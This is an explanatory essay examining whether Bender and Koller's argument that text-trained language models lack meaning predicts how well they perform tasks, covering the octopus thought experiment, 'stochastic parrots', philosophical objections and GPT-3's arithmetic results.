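# Does the argument that language models lack meaning tell us how well they work?

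## What is the argument that language models lack meaning?

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do many tools for programming, translation and search. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Emily M. Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) argued that a system that learns from text alone learns the form of language but cannot learn its meaning. People often reduce their argument to the claim that a language model "only matches patterns".

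That remark raises the question of whether people who use a model should expect it to fail if it only matches patterns. The core of the no-meaning argument is a claim about what a system can learn from a certain kind of data, and we need a further premise to predict how well the system does some task. A person who doesn't understand a contract will usually summarise it badly, but the argument alone doesn't show that the same is true of a model. To set out the argument in full, we start with how developers make these systems.

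### Predicting the next word

Most developers train language models roughly as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. Training begins with a very large body of text, often trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The model takes a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Suppose the stretch is "She poured the coffee into the". A half-trained model might give "cup" a probability of 0.50, "mug" 0.20, "sink" 0.05 and "Thursday" almost nothing (the numbers are invented). If the text actually continues with "mug", the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its predictions, so that "mug" would get a slightly higher probability in that spot. The quantity that training pushes upward is

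L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. With "mug" at 0.20 its term in the sum is log 0.20, about −1.61. Raising the probability to 0.25 brings the term up to about −1.39. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers. To write new text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the step with the longer string.

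That formula contains only tokens and parameters. It doesn't include actual coffee or a person pouring it. The argument that language models lack meaning starts from this fact.

A model with only this training is a "pure" language model, and Bender and Koller reserve the term "language model" for systems of that kind. A pure model continues text, so it may follow a question with three more questions. For the products that most people use in 2026, developers have therefore added post-training, meaning any training after text prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues describe several forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. In preference tuning, people judge the model's outputs, and developers train a second model to imitate those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that the second model scores its outputs higher. For mathematics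 and programming, where software can check an answer, the model can instead make several attempts and receive a reward for each, such as +1 or −1, from a verifier.

Developers also wrap the model in ordinary software called a harness, which builds the prompts, runs tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter, and passes the results back to the model. Many models take in images and audio as well as text. These additions matter for deciding which systems the argument covers, but the argument is easiest to understand for a text-only model without a harness.

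### Form, meaning and communicative intent

Bender and Koller begin by defining form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. They define meaning as the relation between form and something outside language.

The "something outside" is above all communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about by saying something. A person who says "Open the window!" wants a change in a real room. A person who asks when Malala Yousafzai was born wants a fact about a real woman. Intents can also concern abstract or imaginary things, such as bank accounts or a world in a novelist's head. In symbols, the meaning relation is

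M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) such that someone could use the expression e to evoke the intent i. One expression can appear in many pairs. "Is it raining?" can go with the wish to learn about the weather, and also with the wish to put off leaving the house. To understand, on this definition, is to recover i when given e.

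How does a listener manage that? Much of the work falls to what linguists call conventional or standing meaning, the part of an expression's meaning that stays constant across all its contexts of use. Bender and Koller write it as a separate relation,

C ⊆ E × S

which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings s. Each language has its own C. They take no side among the competing theories of what a conventional meaning is, and ask only that it have an interpretation, for instance some way of testing a sentence for truth against a model of the world. So C, like M, ties language to things that are not language. A diagram of a sentence's grammar, however deep, would not count.

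Conversation uses both relations. The speaker has an intent i and chooses an expression e whose conventional meaning s suits it in the situation. The listener reconstructs s from e, then works out i using knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. Sometimes the listener has to infer much of the intent in this second step. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which a photographer asks someone "to do a Napoleon for the camera". No dictionary entry for "Napoleon" covers this, so the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

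Bender has kept to this view since. In her lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (2026), she illustrates her slogan that the meaning is not in the text with an exchange about an umbrella. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other answers yes. The first concludes that the other thinks taking the umbrella is a good idea, and the other objects that she said no such thing. They agree on the conventional meaning of the answer but disagree about what the speaker committed herself to by giving it.

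The training data of a pure language model consist of expressions. M consists of pairs of expressions and intents, and C of pairs of expressions and conventional meanings, so the data contain only one half of each pair. Bender and Koller conclude that the data hold too little signal to learn either relation. The data are like a two-column table with the right-hand column erased. A careful reader could find out which entries in the left-hand column resemble each other and which tend to follow which. Adding more rows would make those findings more precise but would not fill in the right-hand column.

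### The octopus

Bender and Koller made the point vivid with a story, and it is the best-known part of their paper.

Two fluent English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs behind, and A and B discover that they can use them to message each other through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, finds the cable and taps into it. O cannot visit or see either island. He knows no English at first, but he is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and over time he learns to predict with great accuracy how B will respond to each of A's messages. He also notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and he may treat them as roughly interchangeable. But if someone showed him a coconut and a coil of rope, he could not tell which word went with which object.

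After a while O gets lonely, so he cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B. Whether A notices depends on what she talks about.

She mostly wants small talk. The two islanders have spent their evenings exchanging trivial notes about their days, and O can probably produce similar ones. These notes serve a social purpose, so they only need to be coherent as text.

Then A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed building instructions and asks how it went and what he would improve. O cannot build the catapult, because he does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He can only rely on how B responded to messages with similar wording. Perhaps he has noticed that B tended to praise similar messages about mangos and nails, so he sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. If so, Bender and Koller argue, it is because she does all the interpreting. She assumes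 that a person with intentions wrote the reply, and she builds a sensible meaning for words that O sent without one.

Finally an angry bear comes after A. She grabs a couple of sticks and frantically asks B how to make a weapon out of them. Now a reply in the right style is no use. The answer has to connect the words "bear" and "sticks" with actual bears and sticks, and with what one can do to the other. O has no idea what A means, and at this point he would give himself away, if the bear had not eaten A first. (Bender and Koller sent much the same plea to GPT-2, a 2019 model from the company OpenAI, and found nothing in its replies that would have helped her.)

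The octopus's listening corresponds to training, and his impersonation of B corresponds to using the finished model. O is brilliant and can listen for as long as he likes, so if he fails, the reason cannot be stupidity or a shortage of text.

In the story, O has to learn a whole language and also reason his way to useful advice. Bender and Koller add two narrower cases that separate learning meaning from reasoning. In one, someone trains a language model on all the well-formed code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a large public store of software. The training data don't show what any of the programs do when they run. The meaning of a Java program is the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the test is to state the output of a given program. In the other case, a system trains on English text and, separately, on a very large set of photographs, with nothing to link the two.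 The test is to answer questions such as how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous and unfair given the training. They argue that a system that had learned the meaning of Java could run Java, and that the tests are unfair because the data lack the necessary information.

Bender and Koller cite research on how children acquire words to answer the objection that children learn language just by hearing it. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants learned to tell Mandarin speech sounds apart after brief sessions with a live Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from an adult who was attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. On this evidence, children need joint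 attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does, and a text corpus does not provide it.

### The Chinese room and the dictionary

The octopus thought experiment draws on two older ideas. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a library of rule books. The man receives questions in Chinese and follows the rules to produce acceptable Chinese answers. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but Searle held that nothing inside it does.

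In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named a related difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese will find that each definition leads only to more characters. At some point a symbol has to connect with something that is not a symbol. This connection is usually called grounding, and it may come through perception, action or dealings with other people.

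Bender and Koller take from Harnad the idea that symbols don't supply their own meaning, but they disagree with Searle about performance. Searle assumes from the start that his room answers perfectly, so its behaviour can't show that it lacks understanding. Bender and Koller argue that a machine trained on form alone couldn't reach that level. Like their octopus, it would eventually make mistakes, and it would fail a sufficiently sensitive version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through written conversation.

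### The argument at full strength

Put as a series of steps, the no-meaning argument runs like this:

1. To understand an expression is to recover the communicative intent behind it, and that takes a grasp of M and C.
2. M and C both pair expressions with things outside language.
3. The training data of a pure language model contain expressions and nothing else.
4. Expressions alone do not settle what they pair with.
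5. So a pure language model cannot learn M or C, whatever its design and however much text it trains on.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, so a critic would have to challenge that step. Bender and Koller anticipate two objections. The first is that there is an enormous amount of text. They answer that the quantity doesn't matter, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, and an octopus without meaning would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of message and response. The second is that neural networks develop internal representations that look much like meanings. They answer that these representations capture things such as similarity between words, which only weakly reflects meaning. In their view, a representation inside the network isn't a conventional meaning, because it has no interpretation, and it isn't an intent, because it won't get anyone a working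 coconut catapult.

They also write that a language model does learn a reflection of meaning in linguistic form, and that this reflection is very useful in applications. This makes their argument harder to dismiss than the slogan about pattern matching. A single impressive output does not refute it, because they expected models to produce some impressive output.

The argument is also narrower than the claim that language models lack meaning. Bender and Koller say it does not apply to systems that train on other tasks in addition to string prediction, such as reading comprehension tests with labelled answers, because the labels carry information beyond form. They accept that a system could conceivably learn meaning from text paired with photographs or with records of successful interaction, to the extent that the pairing reflects what people intended. They also concede, in the Java case, that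 real code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs that specify which output should follow from which input, and that a learner able to recognise these tests would have partial grounding.

By those standards, a post-trained chatbot that can process images and run code is at best a borderline case. van Duijn and colleagues point out that an agent, meaning a model that acts through a harness, gets feedback from the world on its use of words like "file" and "delete" when it removes a file and can no longer open it. They think this weakens the premise of the octopus story. But they add that most of this feedback reaches the model as text and changes its parameters only if developers later train on it. To their knowledge, nobody has tested whether acting changes the model's internal representations. Bender has continued to apply the argument to large models in general. In an October 2024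 interview published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she describes what large language models do as "form only". She allows that some systems may contain a mapping between text and images, but expects people to overestimate it.

### Stochastic parrots

The argument reached a much wider public through the phrase "stochastic parrot". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities of how the forms combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

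"Stochastic" means random according to a probability distribution. In a conversation she published with Costello and colleagues, Bender explained that the metaphor includes the word because the output need not repeat the training text verbatim. She also said that the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since real parrots have inner lives of some kind.

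The sentence comes from a passage about readers. When people use language, they build a picture of who is speaking and what that person wants. They do this as readily with strangers' writing as face to face, and they also do it with machine text. Bender and colleagues argue that if the text has no communicative intent behind it, readers supply the coherence they find in it. A can make sense of O's messages for the same reason.

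Most of the 2021 paper is about the cost and harm of ever larger language models rather than meaning, and the question in its subtitle is whether they can be too big. Bender and colleagues begin with energy, citing an estimate that one training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They then argue that training data from the web overrepresent dominant viewpoints and can be too vast for anyone to document afterwards. They worry that researchers are working to beat tests of language understanding without learning how to build systems that understand. They also list harms from fluent text that nobody is accountable for. In one case, automatic translation turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him.

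On meaning itself, the 2021 paper mostly restates the 2020 argument. Its parrot passage warned about using language models to generate text from scratch, which was still fairly new, and Bender and her co-authors felt they were taking a risk by raising it. In late 2020, Bender recalled in the interview, most language models were components of larger systems. In automatic transcription, for example, a model would rank candidate word sequences by how closely each resembled ordinary text, while the information itself came from the speaker.

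### Capability and reliability

Whether a system "works" can be a question about its capability or its reliability, and the octopus story is relevant to both. Capability is what a system can do at least some of the time under good conditions. Reliability is how often, and how predictably, it gets things right across the cases it will be used on.

Van Duijn and colleagues describe two common ways of scoring models. Accuracy gives the model one attempt at each problem, while Pass@K gives it K attempts and counts the problem as solved if any of them is correct. The two scores can differ widely. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its accuracy will be about 30% but its Pass@10 will be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Pass@10 may matter most to someone who can easily check answers, say by running the code, but someone who has to act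 on the first answer will get a correct one only about 30% of the time.

A single accuracy percentage also doesn't show which questions a system gets wrong. Suppose two systems are each right nine times in ten. If one makes mistakes only on long sums, its users learn to use a calculator for those. But if the other's errors follow no visible pattern, its users have to check every answer or accept the risk.

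O's small talk is a capability. The catapult and bear examples test his reliability, which is how well he would cope with whatever A sends next. Bender and Koller acknowledge that a system without meaning might score highly "in evaluations where perfection is not expected anyway".

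## Does lacking meaning imply doing worse at tasks?

To get from the no-meaning argument to a forecast about performance, someone has to add a premise. Written out for some task T, the inference is:

1. The model lacks meaning.
2. Nothing can do T well without meaning.
3. So the model will do T badly.

Line 2 is the bridge premise. Without it, line 1 implies nothing about how well the model does T. Shopkeepers trust a pocket calculator to add up a bill even though it has no grasp of money, because they don't believe that adding requires understanding.

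The gap is easy to miss because a similar claim is so plausible. Bender and Koller remark that a system that had learned the meaning of Java could run Java. Here, learning the meaning is enough for success. The bridge premise is that success requires learning the meaning, which could be false even if learning the meaning always brought success. For example, anyone who has learned French can order lunch in Paris, but so can a tourist with a phrasebook.

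The forecast depends on both line 1 and line 2. If the model does T well, at least one of them is false, but the success alone doesn't show which. Someone who is sure that the model lacks meaning will conclude that T never required it, while someone who is sure that T requires meaning will conclude that the model has some. Both can keep the view they started with. But each success shortens the list of tasks that the first person can say require meaning. If that list gets short enough, the claim that the model lacks meaning will stop mattering to people who only want the tasks done.

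A weaker bridge premise is that meaning helps with T. This is easier to believe, but it supports only the weaker forecast that the model will do worse at T than it would have done with meaning. That doesn't establish how the model compares with a person, who has meaning but hasn't read trillions of words.

### Which tasks need which kind of understanding?

Nobody can assess the bridge premise for "language tasks" in general. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argue that critics of language models treat understanding as one thing when it is several. With the word "door", for example, one person can use it correctly in sentences, another can point to a door, and a third can recognise "door!" as a request for help when somebody with their arms full shouts it. Sahlgren and Carlsson call these structural, referential and social understanding. They tentatively add performative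 understanding, which is being able to carry out, or at least attempt, the action. A person may have some of these without the others, as when someone who knows what a door is answers the shout with "yes, it is" and misses the request.

Different tasks plausibly need different items from this list. Writing an essay about acrobatics takes structural understanding, while doing a backflip on request takes a body. So a bridge premise may be true for some tasks and senses of "understanding" but false for others. Bender and Koller define understanding as recovering the speaker's intent, which Sahlgren and Carlsson think mostly concerns the social kind of understanding. They argue that the definition has an odd consequence. Under it, a simple scripted chatbot that books restaurant tables by sorting each reply into one of a few preset intents would understand language better than a model with near-human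 scores on reading comprehension.

This is a little unfair, since Bender and Koller also require a grasp of conventional meaning, which the booking script has for at most a handful of phrases. But it shows that ranking systems by how well they recover intents could give a very different order from ranking them by how much they can do.

A test may also be easier than the task it is meant to measure. Bender and Koller describe two cases involving BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of comprehending arguments because certain words gave away the answers. When researchers evened out those words by adding copies of the questions with one part negated, its score dropped to chance. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, BERT had relied on how much the wording of the two sentences overlapped. It scored well below chance on questions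 that researchers wrote to defeat this shortcut. Both tasks may require meaning, even though a model could do well on the original tests without it.

Bender and Koller conclude from cases like these that if a system beats the rate at which human annotators agree with each other, the test probably has statistical artifacts. This was good advice about the datasets of the time, many of which crowdworkers had written under artificial conditions. It would be dangerous as a general rule, because low scores would count against the model while very high scores would count against the test. Altering the questions and seeing how the model does, as the researchers did with BERT, avoids this problem because the result can count for or against the model.

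### A definition or a prediction?

People who argue about whether models "lack meaning" often talk past each other because they have two different claims in mind.

On the definitional reading, whether a system has meaning depends on what it is or how it came by its words, and no behaviour counts as evidence either way. The standard example is Searle's Chinese room, which gives perfect answers without understanding. People who cite Searle against chatbots tend to overlook that, if his story is coherent, a system could do every written task perfectly without understanding, which makes the bridge premise false for all such tasks. Someone who accepts Searle's conclusion therefore can't use the lack of understanding to predict bad answers.

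On the predictive reading, a lack of meaning must eventually affect behaviour. Bender and Koller take this view, writing that a system with only form to learn from "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it can't connect its utterances to the world. They add that this holds whether or not passing the test would make a system intelligent.

Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, attacks both readings. On the definitional reading, Gyges says, the conclusion "is contained in the premises". If meaning has to involve something outside language and the data contain only language, then the data contain no meaning, and no observation could show otherwise. Gyges also calls the argument empirically false, because some text-only models can tell people how to build a catapult. A single claim can't be both true by definition and empirically false, so both objections can hold only if they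 address different claims.

The charge of circularity also goes too far. The training data contain only expressions by definition, but whether anyone could work out from them what the expressions pair with depends on how much information the patterns in the text hold. The claim that nobody could do this can therefore turn out to be false, and Bender and Koller treat it as having observable consequences when they say that a network's internal representations won't suffice to build a coconut catapult.

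The prediction that a model will fail a "sufficiently sensitive test" could be true of a useless system or of one that almost never goes wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives itself away in one message out of every 1,000, at random. A judge who exchanges 100 messages with it will catch it with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. A judge who exchanges 5,000 messages will catch it with probability 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. The model therefore fails a sufficiently sensitive test even though 99.9% of its messages are fine. And unless somebody specifies the test in advance, a defender of the prediction can answer any pass by saying that the test wasn't sensitive enough.

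A system could fail the test that Bender and Koller have in mind by being better than people at something. Their test is a version of the Turing test, and Sugawara and Tsugita (2023), in *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, note that machines have to hide their inhuman abilities to pass such a test. In the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test, a winning program sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. Judges in the same competition mistook a human for a machine because the human had written long, informative paragraphs of good prose. A very sensitive judge would detect a system with better-than-human abilities more easily.

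Turing himself offered the test only as a sufficient condition for intelligence. As Sugawara and Tsugita point out, that leaves open what to conclude when a system fails, and so the octopus could fail to pass for an islander and still understand English. They recommend treating any such test as a source of inductive evidence. On their proposal, a system x understands language under a condition c when an average observer, having seen how x does on a test under c, gives the hypothesis "x understands language under c" a probability above some threshold:

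P(x understands under c | results of x under c) > t

Here c specifies the task, the skills, the source of the data and the format of questions and answers. The people with a stake in the result choose c to suit their purposes. This definition makes understanding depend on the observer, which Bender and Koller would presumably reject, since they put so much effort into explaining why observers get fooled. But one can specify these things without accepting the definition. Nobody can check the claim that a model "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" until someone says which test, but somebody can check the claim that it "will get fewer than 80% of these contracts right."

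### Would a system without meaning have to memorise everything?

Bender and Koller expect a system without meaning to get stuck eventually, because it would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers first list every sensible conversation that could fit into, say, an hour of typing. When a judge types a message, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts exactly as the current one has and types its next line. It could converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but it only looks up its replies, and Block concluded that it has no intelligence. He took this to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

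Block's machine supports the definitional reading, and it also shows why memorising replies wouldn't work in practice. If a speaker has ten sensible choices at each word of a twenty-word message, there are 10²⁰ possible messages, and a conversation of twenty such messages could go 10⁴⁰⁰ ways. Physicists estimate that the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. The list for a one-hour conversation is finite, so "infinitely many" is an exaggeration for any conversation with a time limit, but nobody could build the machine. Bender and Koller are right that a system can't get through open-ended conversation on stored replies.

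However, this doesn't show that the system needs meaning, because it could follow rules instead of storing answers. There are a trillion ordered pairs of whole numbers below a million. A child who memorises the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying can add any of these pairs, nearly all of which the child has never seen. This method generalises over form. It uses only the digits, so it gives correct answers to new sums without a giant table or any knowledge of what the numbers count.

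Bender and Koller's octopus generalises too, since he answers the catapult message by analogy with earlier ones. Their best reply to the objection is probably that learning from text produces this kind of generalising, which leads to answers like "Cool idea, great job!" The digits also contain everything that determines the answer, whereas when A is running from a bear, much of what determines a good answer is on the island and was never sent through the cable.

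That is a reasonable answer, but it replaces the problem of infinitely many messages with the question of whether the regularities in a body of text, together with what the user types, carry the information that a particular task needs. Sahlgren and Carlsson make this point by changing the story. They agree that an octopus who had only ever heard two islanders couldn't generalise beyond them. But if he had instead tapped the transatlantic internet cable and read all the world's web traffic for twenty years, they find it quite realistic that he could say something reasonably creative about fending off a bear with sticks, although he still couldn't recognise a bear. If so, the amount and variety of text matter a good deal to performance, even if, as Bender and Koller hold, they are irrelevant to whether the system has learned meaning.

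### The translation passage

Near the end of their paper, Bender and Koller consider a result in machine translation that would have seriously challenged their argument. Translation systems normally learn from sentence pairs, such as an English sentence and its French version. In 2018 researchers were training systems without translated text, using separate collections of English and French with nothing to show which sentences corresponded.

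This works better than one might expect. Words for similar things tend to have similar neighbours in both languages, so a system can roughly match the two vocabularies. It then uses that match to translate real French sentences into bad English, and trains on recovering the original French from the bad English. It does the same in the other direction. Each round improves the translations, which gives the system better training material for the next.

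Bender and Koller say that if translation systems that learn without sentence pairs became as accurate as those that learn from them, this "would seem" to contradict their conclusion that meaning can't be learned from form. But they add that their argument would then imply, perhaps surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require a system to understand either language.

The inference at the start of this section can fail in these two ways. Accurate translation would contradict their conclusion only if it requires meaning, because a system that translated accurately must then have learned some. If translation doesn't require meaning, the bridge premise is false for translation, and the system's success doesn't affect their conclusion. They mention both possibilities and don't choose between them. Choosing beforehand would have made this a stronger test of the argument, because translation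 is an unusually good candidate for a task that needs meaning. For example, "bank" becomes one French word if the sentence is about money and another if it is about a river. If a system can consistently get such things right without meaning, it is hard to name a written task for which the bridge premise is safe to assume.

Bender and Koller treat summarising in much the same way. Researchers had found that GPT-2 would summarise a text if they put "tl;dr" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") after it. Bender and Koller comment that, depending on one's perspective, either the system reliably finds summaries without understanding the text, or the cue supplies a signal that goes beyond pure form. A good summary is compatible with their argument on either view.

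Later results in translation didn't meet Bender and Koller's condition of equal accuracy. Kim, Graça and Ney tested unsupervised translation on ten tasks in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020). It did badly when the two languages were dissimilar or when the two sets of text covered different subjects. In all their experiments, systems trained on just 50,000 sentence pairs did better.

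Large language models then became good at translation without any special training for it. This doesn't show that a model can learn to translate from separate, unpaired texts in each language, because their training text also includes translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (2023), Briakou, Cherry and Foster searched the training data of PaLM, a large Google model, and found more than 30 million translation pairs, covering at least 44 languages, that nobody had deliberately included. The pairs helped PaLM translate, though they mattered less for larger versions.

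Those pairs are hard to classify. A French sentence next to its English translation is still only text, so a model that learned from it has seen only form. On the other hand, Bender and Koller allow that data can go beyond form when somebody has explicitly marked how one piece of text relates to another in meaning, and a page labeled as a translation comes close to that. If the pairs are only form, then PaLM either learned some meaning from form or translated without any, which is the same dilemma as before. If they go beyond form, then ordinary web text isn't pure form, and the no-meaning argument applies to fewer models than people assume.

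### Is "stochastic parrot" a prediction?

By 2026 the public argument was mostly about the phrase "stochastic parrot" and much less about the 2020 paper. Many critics treat the phrase as a forecast that language models would never do anything impressive, and consider it refuted. Bender rejects this reading, and stated in May 2026 that "stochastic parrots" is neither an argument nor an empirical hypothesis. She describes it similarly in WHYY's public radio piece *Artificial voices sound like us*, as "a way to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding".

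Margaret Mitchell, another co-author of the 2021 paper, defended the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a March 2026 blog post. She applies it to language models but not to "AI systems," which she says are something else. She says the phrase was meant to name an error in logic, in which people conclude that a fluent machine is intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence.

The critics have a fair reply, because the 2021 sentence does seem to describe how a language model works, and "haphazardly" could be wrong. Gyges reads the sentence as an empirical claim and argues that the internal representations of these systems are too well structured for it to be true. Another critic complained in 2026 that nobody had ever defined the phrase precisely, which lets people who lose the argument on one meaning switch to another. This critic separated seven claims that people make with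 the phrase, which differ a lot in whether good performance would count against them.

| What people may mean by "stochastic parrot" | Would good performance count against it? |
|---|---|
| The model only tracks which tokens tend to follow which | Yes, if the model copes with new cases that such a record couldn't cover |
| The model lacks the inner operations that make up reasoning | Only if the right answers in the right circumstances are enough for reasoning |
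| Its competence is a surface pattern left by training, and will collapse in unfamiliar conditions | Yes, if it performs well in unfamiliar conditions |
| It can't update its beliefs after training | Yes, unless changes within one conversation don't count as updating |
| It can't commit itself to a claim or answer for one | No |
| It has no goals of its own | Only if goal-directed behaviour is enough for having goals |
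| It lacks consciousness, a soul or something else beyond computation | No |

The list has no separate entry for the claim that the model has no link from words to things, even though that is the claim Bender and Koller argued for. Only the claim about collapse in unfamiliar conditions is itself a prediction of poor performance. The others need a further premise to imply it. For example, the claim that a model can't be held accountable for what it says would remain true of a model that never made a mistake, and it might still be a good reason not to let the model sign off on a building's safety.

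Bender's best reply to the critics is that they are refuting something she didn't say. Her metaphor is a warning to readers not to supply the meaning themselves, and it doesn't become false when the model's output improves. If anything, readers then need the warning more. This seems right about the phrase, but it doesn't cover the 2020 paper, whose claim about the sensitive test is a prediction, though a loose one. If the phrase isn't an empirical hypothesis, as Bender says, benchmark scores can't refute it, but it also can't be used to infer that a model will fail at a given job.

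Mitchell is right that it is an error to infer intelligence from fluency, but it would be just as much of an error to conclude that a model's answers must be bad because it predicts text by a procedure unlike a human's. Gyges worries that critics who make this second error and deny that the systems work will have trouble explaining why the systems are dangerous. It wouldn't matter that students can get a language model to write their papers if the papers were always useless, and nobody would need to oppose governments using such models for surveillance if the models couldn't do it.

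### Words that refer without skill

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) give reasons to think that a system could also have meaning, or an important part of it, and still do badly at tasks. Their paper, *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, is about reference, the connection between a word and the thing it stands for.

"Do Language Models' Words Refer?" starts with an example set at a picnic. Ants crawling through the sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and at the same moment a text message with those words arrives from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Kurt Gödel proved the result.

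Suppose Luke had read only one sentence about Peano, and it contained the same mistake, so that the one thing he believed about Peano was true only of Gödel. He has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, but his message is still about Peano. According to externalism, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, this is because Luke picked up the name from speakers whose use of it goes back, through a chain of causes, to Peano himself. What a word refers to can also depend on experts to whom the speaker defers. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still says something false when they point at an elm and call it a beech.

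The text that a language model trains on has a history of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen say critics are therefore wrong to describe the input as bare form, because it consists of forms that people have used to refer to things. They think that history may be enough to make the model's words refer, even if the model has no access to it. In their view, this depends on whether the model belongs to the linguistic community, and they claim no decisive argument on that question. Models do take part in conversation in fairly ordinary ways. But perhaps a speaker must also intend to use a word as the community does, an intention that Luke and small children have without thinking about it and that ants lack. They say it is an open question whether a language model can have even so slight an intention.

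Mandelkern and Linzen note that this doesn't directly contradict Bender and Koller, who ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world, and who mean more by "meaning" than reference. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether the model's words refer to things in the world. Those words could refer even if the model has learned very little.

For the same reason, we can't tell how well a model performs from whether its words refer. Luke refers to Peano, but he would lose the mark if he wrote his sentence in the exam. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model's words might refer to the things in some field even if the model is totally incompetent about the facts of that field.

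Twin Earth, a thought experiment they borrow from Putnam, separates meaning from performance even more sharply. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people there talk exactly as people here do, but their word "water" refers to XYZ. If the two planets have produced the same text, engineers on each could train the same model on it and end up with identical parameters. On the externalist view, if the models' words refer at all, "water" refers to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's. Yet the models will give the same instructions for boiling an egg and get the same score on every written test.

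## What did the authors expect models to fail at, and what happened?

Four of the predictions in Bender and Koller's paper are specific enough to check. They concern a sum, a plea for help with a bear, a Java program and a photograph. Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on the sum and the plea in December 2019, but argued the other two cases without testing a model. Results from later models are relevant to all four, but they count for or against the claim only if the model was trained on form alone, without data linking words to what they mean.

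### Three plus five

Bender and Koller were interested in arithmetic because of DROP, a reading test whose questions require simple sums on facts from a paragraph. They held that answering these questions requires interpreting language into an external world, in this case "the world of arithmetic". So they typed "Three plus five equals" into a website running the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and reported the first five completions.

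Four of the completions gave seven, six, ten and five. The other gave no number and turned into a scene of characters talking about something else. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

That is a bold prediction, since it covers every model of this kind at any size, and it was already wrong when their paper came out in July 2020. In May, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had released *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. They had trained GPT-3 on text prediction alone. To test its arithmetic they made up ten types of problem, drew 2,000 random instances of each, and accepted only exactly correct answers. GPT-3 had no calculator and no special training for the tests. In one condition the prompt included some solved examples, such as 48 plus 76 with the answer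 124, before the new question. In another it contained no solved examples. *A Survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists both sets of scores, rounded here:

| Addition problems | Correct without examples | Correct with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 77% | 100% |
| Three digits | 34% | 80% |
| Four digits | 4% | 26% |
| Five digits | 1% | 9% |

To check whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers, Brown and colleagues searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test and found 17. The search covered only two ways of writing a sum, so it could have missed some, but hardly enough to explain a score of 80%. Many of the wrong answers also matched what you get by forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was calculating rather than recalling answers.

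So a pure language model can add small numbers. The same experiment also casts doubt on Bender and Koller's reason for thinking it couldn't. Brown and colleagues tested smaller models of the same type, which did poorly even with solved examples in the prompt. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only half the time, and every other type of problem less than 10% of the time. All the models learned from form alone, so if a lack of meaning had caused GPT-2's wrong sums, the largest model should have failed too.

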